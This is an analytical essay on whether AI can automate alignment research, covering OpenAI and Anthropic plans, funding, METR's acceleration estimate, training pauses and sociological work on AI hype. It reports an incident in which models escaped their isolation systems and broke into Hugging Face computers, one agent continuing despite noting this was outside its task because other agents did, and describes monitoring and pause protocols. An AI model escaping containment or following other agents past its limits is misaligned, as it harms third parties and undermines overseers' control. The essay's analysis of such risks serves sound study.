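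In 2023, OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher and use it to solve the main technical problems of superintelligence alignment by July 2027. Its target date for an automated researcher of any kind is now March 2028, eight months after it had planned to solve those problems. Pachocki wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer, and called for slowdowns until developers share safety standards.

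## What the promise that AI will align AI does now

People have already taken jobs, set up grants and planned research because they expect AI to align AI. These effects are harder to trace than those of the promises about nanotechnology or carbon removal, because this promise is tied to a much larger one. AI companies say they will soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The larger promise attracts most of the money, which would have arrived even if nobody had proposed automated alignment research.

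### A small budget beside a large one

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) reports the larger sums. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, and in April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. Much of that value rested on promises about the future. An investor who bought in at that price and wants a 10 per cent annual return needs the company to be worth about $778 billion in 2035. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly defined AGI as a system that generates at least $100 billion in profits, a definition that doesn't require the system to be aligned.

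Far less money was offered for aligning such systems. In December 2023 OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $10 million for research on aligning AI smarter than people. OpenAI's 2025 funding round was 4,000 times as large. Laboratories and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and they needed no experience in alignment. The grants probably brought some new people into the field, though others will have renamed work they were already doing, as chemists did with nanotechnology.

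The promise also created jobs and claims on computing power, but fewer than one would expect from OpenAI's 2023 pledge. Leike was already leading alignment research at OpenAI before the pledge, so some of the jobs on the superalignment team would have existed anyway.

General AI spending also paid for the agents themselves. Anthropic ran its 2026 alignment experiments with Claude models it had built to sell, largely to programmers and businesses. The April study was cheap because its budget didn't have to cover developing the model. The promise mainly affects what people use the agents for.

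OpenAI's largest recent commitment of computing power to safety followed a security breach. During internal tests in 2026, its models escaped the systems meant to isolate them and broke into computers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes software that checks a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, this adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it covers. If it covers more than a tenth of OpenAI's computing, it already uses a larger share than the 1 to 2 per cent that the superalignment team reportedly received. AI systems are therefore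 doing much routine safety work, but monitoring a model is a different task from working out how to align the next one.

### Work that agents can score

Agents do best at research with a clear measure of success, so laboratories may neglect research without one. Suppose a laboratory has ten alignment researchers. Six run experiments with clear scores, and four work on harder questions, such as how much a model's behaviour in tests reveals about its behaviour in use. Agents then take over the experiments. The director could move the six to the harder questions, which would more than double the effort on them. But she might instead notice that the agents produce a result every week while the four researchers produce one a year, and ask all ten to supervise agents.

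Budgets and job descriptions from before and after the agents arrived would show which of these is happening, but the available evidence is indirect. *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023) reports interviews with 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly conducted between 2017 and 2019. Some tailored their proposals to whatever governments wanted to fund, and many admitted they often had to exaggerate slightly to win money. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar shift in 2023, when academics and charities had to present their work as a contribution to AI, or a criticism of it, to get funding. Researchers evidently adapt their work to the funding available, so they would probably also favor problems that give cheap and fast results. But neither work examined how alignment researchers choose between problems.

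Anthropic's second study recommended a division of labour in which people choose what to measure. This could protect the harder work, as long as laboratories keep paying people to do it.

Some questions may not fit this division. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects to treating alignment as a problem that researchers can solve once and then leave. He argues that people disagree about what they want from AI, that no general procedure can guarantee a complex system's behaviour in every situation, and that systems that are safe individually can do harm together. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent noted that the break-in was outside its intended task but continued, partly because other agents were doing it. An experiment on a single model would miss this influence of other agents.

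Großmann also describes "performative target shift", a problem much like performativity. People who use AI systems every day may gradually change their minds about what such systems should be allowed to do. A system could then score better on a test of human approval because it had changed people's views.

These are good reasons to distrust any announcement that AI has "solved" alignment, but weaker reasons to distrust automated research. Großmann's mathematical limits concern the worst case, and he accepts that researchers can solve narrow problems under restricted conditions. If alignment is a permanent task, like preventing disease, a large supply of cheap automated researchers may be more useful.

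### What the companies' safety plans rely on

Developers' decisions about present models mostly don't depend on future automated researchers. Two examples from OpenAI concern evidence that people can examine now. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI would like this documentation to become a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation, but calls that an "aspirational north star". In November, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI also began letting four outside groups examine its models' alignment and its safeguards from inside the company.

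Leike's longer-term plan depends on first building a trustworthy automated researcher, and OpenAI also expects to use automated researchers for alignment. If these systems turn out good at measurable tasks but poor at others, the companies will need another way to make much more capable models safe.

One alternative is to slow development, which would give human researchers more time even if automated alignment research failed. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for both developers and governments to help control the pace of frontier development so that safety can keep up. A developer could make its dependence on the promise clearer by stating which models it would not train if automated researchers had not passed a specified test by a set date. Climate planners can similarly set separate targets for emissions cuts and carbon removal.

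### Two ways that belief could matter

Belief in automated alignment research could make it more likely to succeed. If executives and funders expect it to work, they give alignment teams more computing power, talented people join, and the methods improve sooner. But executives may decide they can develop more capable models faster because AI will deal with the dangers later, much as the prospect of carbon removal may delay emissions cuts. They may also train fewer human researchers and drop approaches that don't use agents.

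Both effects can be real at once. What matters is whether alignment methods are ready before the models that need them, as these invented figures illustrate.

| Situation | Alignment methods ready in | Dangerous models arrive in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people believe the promise | 8 years | 7 years | Methods 1 year late |
| Belief mainly brings resources | 5 years | 6 years | Methods 1 year early |
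| Belief mainly excuses speed | 6 years | 4 years | Methods 2 years late |

The belief-outcome curve slopes upwards if the second row describes what happens as belief grows, and downwards if the third row does. Even in the third row, alignment research goes better than it would have without the promise. Measuring only the quality of alignment methods would therefore make the promise look successful, although the promise put people in more danger.

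The slope may also depend on who holds the belief. A young researcher who is confident in automated alignment may join an alignment team, while a chief executive who is just as confident may approve a larger training run. If competition alone sets the speed of AI development, belief in automated alignment will hardly affect when dangerous models arrive, and the extra resources it brings to alignment work will be almost entirely beneficial.

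### Faster progress at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI development. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Those dates come from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

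METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI, which implies that progress without that help would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before. The size of the speed-up is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

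The estimate affects how to read the table above. If dangerous models were six years away at the old pace, they are three years away at twice that pace, and alignment research has to double its speed to keep up. It may be doing so, because alignment researchers use the same agents. But METR measured progress in capabilities, and much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which is also where automated alignment research does best. Research on the harder questions could be falling behind even if measurable alignment work is keeping pace. Nobody can tell without a similar study of alignment research, which could, for example, track how long teams take to correct each newly discovered failure.

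The estimate doesn't show that belief in automated alignment caused the speed-up. Anthropic has customers and competitors, so its engineers would use AI to write code even if they expected no help with alignment. To support the third row of the table, researchers would need evidence, such as board papers or minutes of a meeting about starting a training run, that someone approved faster work because they expected AI to handle the risks.

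Anthropic had at least said in advance what speed of progress would concern it. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company's safety policy sets the threshold at progress that is, or that the company expects to be, twice as fast as before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

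*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up below a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The gap of 0.03 between that figure and two is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate, but it can determine whether a company has to announce that it has reached the threshold. Anthropic announced that it had done so on 10 November, in an amended securities filing, and said it was relying on what it expected from future models. The threshold worked in that the company eventually declared it met, but outsiders needed unusual access to find out how close the company had been in the summer.

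### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI has slowed down several times, even though it made the boldest promise about automated alignment. We would not expect this if belief in automated alignment made developers complacent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer of 2026 because of the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. The company also put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

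OpenAI also changed its procedures. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the new monitoring should alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If staff can't confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they have to pause the run. When OpenAI moved its work to more secure systems, it moved safety and alignment work first, while many other projects waited. This gave alignment researchers an advantage over their colleagues for a short time, as in the second row of the table.

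However, the pauses together lasted less than four weeks and didn't stop all training. If a company's progress has doubled in speed, it can stop for a month and still achieve in a year what used to take 22 months. The pauses also followed incidents that OpenAI could hardly ignore, so they don't show what it would do about a danger that hadn't yet caused trouble.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Here the company gave up a planned product because of a measured failure, not a break-in. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the sacrifice was moderate. But the decision shows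 that expecting future AI to solve alignment doesn't always lead a company to ignore current alignment problems.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is another counterexample, since he wants AI to do alignment research but has also called for slowdowns. Brinsa reports that in September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called on the industry to slow down. A month earlier, Anthropic had said that it did not need to slow down itself, so a call for the industry to slow down is weak evidence that any one company will. Competition probably explains this gap better than faith in automated alignment does, since a company may think everyone should slow down and still be unwilling to go first.

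### Who is certain?

If MacKenzie's certainty trough applies here, the researchers who build automated alignment systems should have doubts, the executives and investors who rely on them should be confident, and opponents should have doubts too. The evidence fits parts of this prediction. Anthropic's researchers listed many ways their agents fell short, the specialists Galanos interviewed worried that hype would raise expectations beyond what they could deliver, and opponents certainly have doubts.

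The disagreement among insiders fits less well. Leike and Pachocki have both led research at OpenAI, so they are about equally close to the technical work, but Leike sounded much more optimistic. Pachocki wrote several months later, when monitoring had become less dependable, which may explain some of the difference. Their views also overlap, since someone can think a problem is solvable and still think people need more time to solve it.

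Both men were writing for the public and had a company to represent, so Brown and Michael's distinction between a scientist's two roles doesn't help much here. The model's biggest gap is in the middle of the graph, where investors and business customers may be sure that AI will align AI or may never have thought about it. A survey could ask alignment researchers, other engineers at the same companies, investors and outside critics the same question, such as how likely AI is to do most alignment research reliably by the end of 2028. If distance from the work matters, the investors should give the most confident answers.

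### Three studies of AI promises

Sociologists have written a good deal about the promises of AI companies, but almost nothing about the promise that AI will align AI. Belsunces Gonçalves studied statements and documents by AGI's leading promoters and coined the term "deep hype" for what they contain. Deep hype is the promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time. People can soon judge a product that has been hyped in the ordinary way, but nobody can check this promise, so the excitement can continue for decades. Belsunces Gonçalves finds nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain deep hype, including what AGI is, when it will arrive and how it will make money.

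The promise that AI will align AI does not appear in the study and only partly fits the definition. OpenAI's 2023 promise had a deadline close enough for people to check, but it defined success loosely, and the company has since changed its dates.

Sam Altman, one of the study's examples, runs OpenAI and also co-founded Worldcoin, which offers a way to prove one's identity in a world full of AI. He therefore supplies both the problem and the solution. A company that builds powerful AI and promises that the same AI will make itself safe is in much the same position, so the example is more relevant to alignment than the study's author says.

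Belsunces Gonçalves also states that AGI "is not technically feasible" and describes it as always just out of reach. That was too strong in 2025, when researchers disagreed about it, and it looks weaker now. By late 2026 AI agents were completing research tasks that would take a skilled person several days, and Anthropic's models were probably improving twice as fast with their help. The dates quoted in the study also haven't receded much. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028, and in 2025 his colleague Demis Hassabis expected it to begin in 2030. Those dates are only two years apart, though the forecasts were made fourteen years apart and the two men may have meant different things. AI still does little high-level research planning, so the companies haven't fully kept the promise of AGI, but an analysis can no longer safely assume that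 AGI isn't feasible.

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares just two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's much longer *Machines of Loving Grace*. Both present powerful AI as the next stage of history, mention risks before returning to the benefits, and describe a future that seems to need companies like theirs without advertising them directly. Altman and Amodei also distance themselves from hype before making enormous predictions. Amodei, for example, says he dislikes AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts the cure of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. Barkett concludes that the similarities come partly from the two companies' shared position, not only from their leaders' personalities.

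The essays contain little about how anyone would align AI, and Barkett doesn't examine alignment claims. But the study offers a useful test for them, which is whether removing an admission of risk would change the rest of the argument. In Barkett's view, Amodei's opening caveats fail this test. OpenAI did somewhat better in its 2022 alignment plan by naming a problem that could make the whole plan fail. Pachocki's admission that monitoring is becoming less reliable passes more clearly, since he used it to argue for slowing down.

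Barkett doesn't judge whether the predictions will come true, so later progress in AI can't refute the analysis. Vertesi and colleagues do comment on the technology. They use existing research in sociology and communication, not new data, to argue that public debates about AI act as "decoys". In their account, while critics discuss what AI is, whether it is inevitable or how to make it safe, a small group of companies and investors gains control of chips, data centres and money. They mention alignment only briefly, as part of the safety decoy. They argue that companies that warn of extinction can present themselves as best placed to prevent it.

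Their paper, from April 2026, attributes AI's effects on society to this network of power rather than to the abilities of a "sycophantic chatbot or sloppy video generator". METR's findings make that description hard to defend, but their main argument still holds and may even be stronger. If AI speeds up AI research, the companies with the best models gain a growing advantage over everyone else. Anthropic's redactions illustrate the point, because the public has to rely on METR's judgement of evidence that the company controls.

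### Criti-hype and other objections

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel warned in *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021) about "criti-hype", in which critics accept a promoter's claims about a technology but turn the hopes into fears. Someone who warns that automated researchers will soon control all safety work advertises those systems' abilities as effectively as the company that sells them. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) worry similarly about extinction scenarios. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. But they searched two academic databases in September 2024, so they missed the blogs and company reports in which much alignment research first appears, as well as everything published since.

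The charge of criti-hype is fair when a critic's only evidence is the promoter's word. It applies less well when outsiders have measured what the technology does, because a critic who repeats the claim is then reporting a result. It also doesn't apply to the AI Security Institute researchers' main criticism of automated alignment research, which is that the agents may fail without anyone noticing.

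Vertesi and colleagues direct a version of the complaint at critics in general, who in their view help build what they attack. Their theory risks being impossible to disprove, because it can explain a company's resistance to regulation as protecting its power and a request for regulation as a decoy. They partly avoid this problem by naming measures that would reduce the companies' power, including stronger competition law and higher taxes on capital gains. One could therefore test the theory by checking whether companies that welcome safety rules fight these measures.

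Another objection is that two essays, or a selection of leaders' statements, are too little evidence for conclusions about an industry. Barkett chose two visionary essays, and texts of that type will have a lot in common. The reply is that close reading can show how a promise persuades, which a count of a thousand documents might miss, and Barkett says that the study can't show whether readers were persuaded. Still, the claim that the companies' position produces this kind of writing needs a wider comparison. Researchers could include other developers and compare the essays with the same companies' risk reports, where lawyers and engineers have more reason to be careful.

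Finally, a promise can be useful to the people who make it and also be true. Suppose we think there is a 40 per cent chance that AI will be able to align its successors. If companies would promise this whether or not it was true, their promise isn't evidence either way, and we should stay at 40 per cent. If they would always make the promise when it was true but only half the time when it was false, hearing it should raise our estimate to 57 per cent (0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.3)). A company's financial interest can make its promise useless as evidence, but it isn't by itself a reason to lower our estimate.

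Sociologists can reply that they set out to show what people do because of the promise, not that it is false. This defends Barkett, who keeps the two questions apart, but not Belsunces Gonçalves, who treats AGI as fiction partly because investors find it so useful. Experiments are better evidence than motives about whether AI can align AI. The finding that Anthropic's best automated method made no significant difference to a larger commercial model is a better reason for doubt than anything the company stood to gain.
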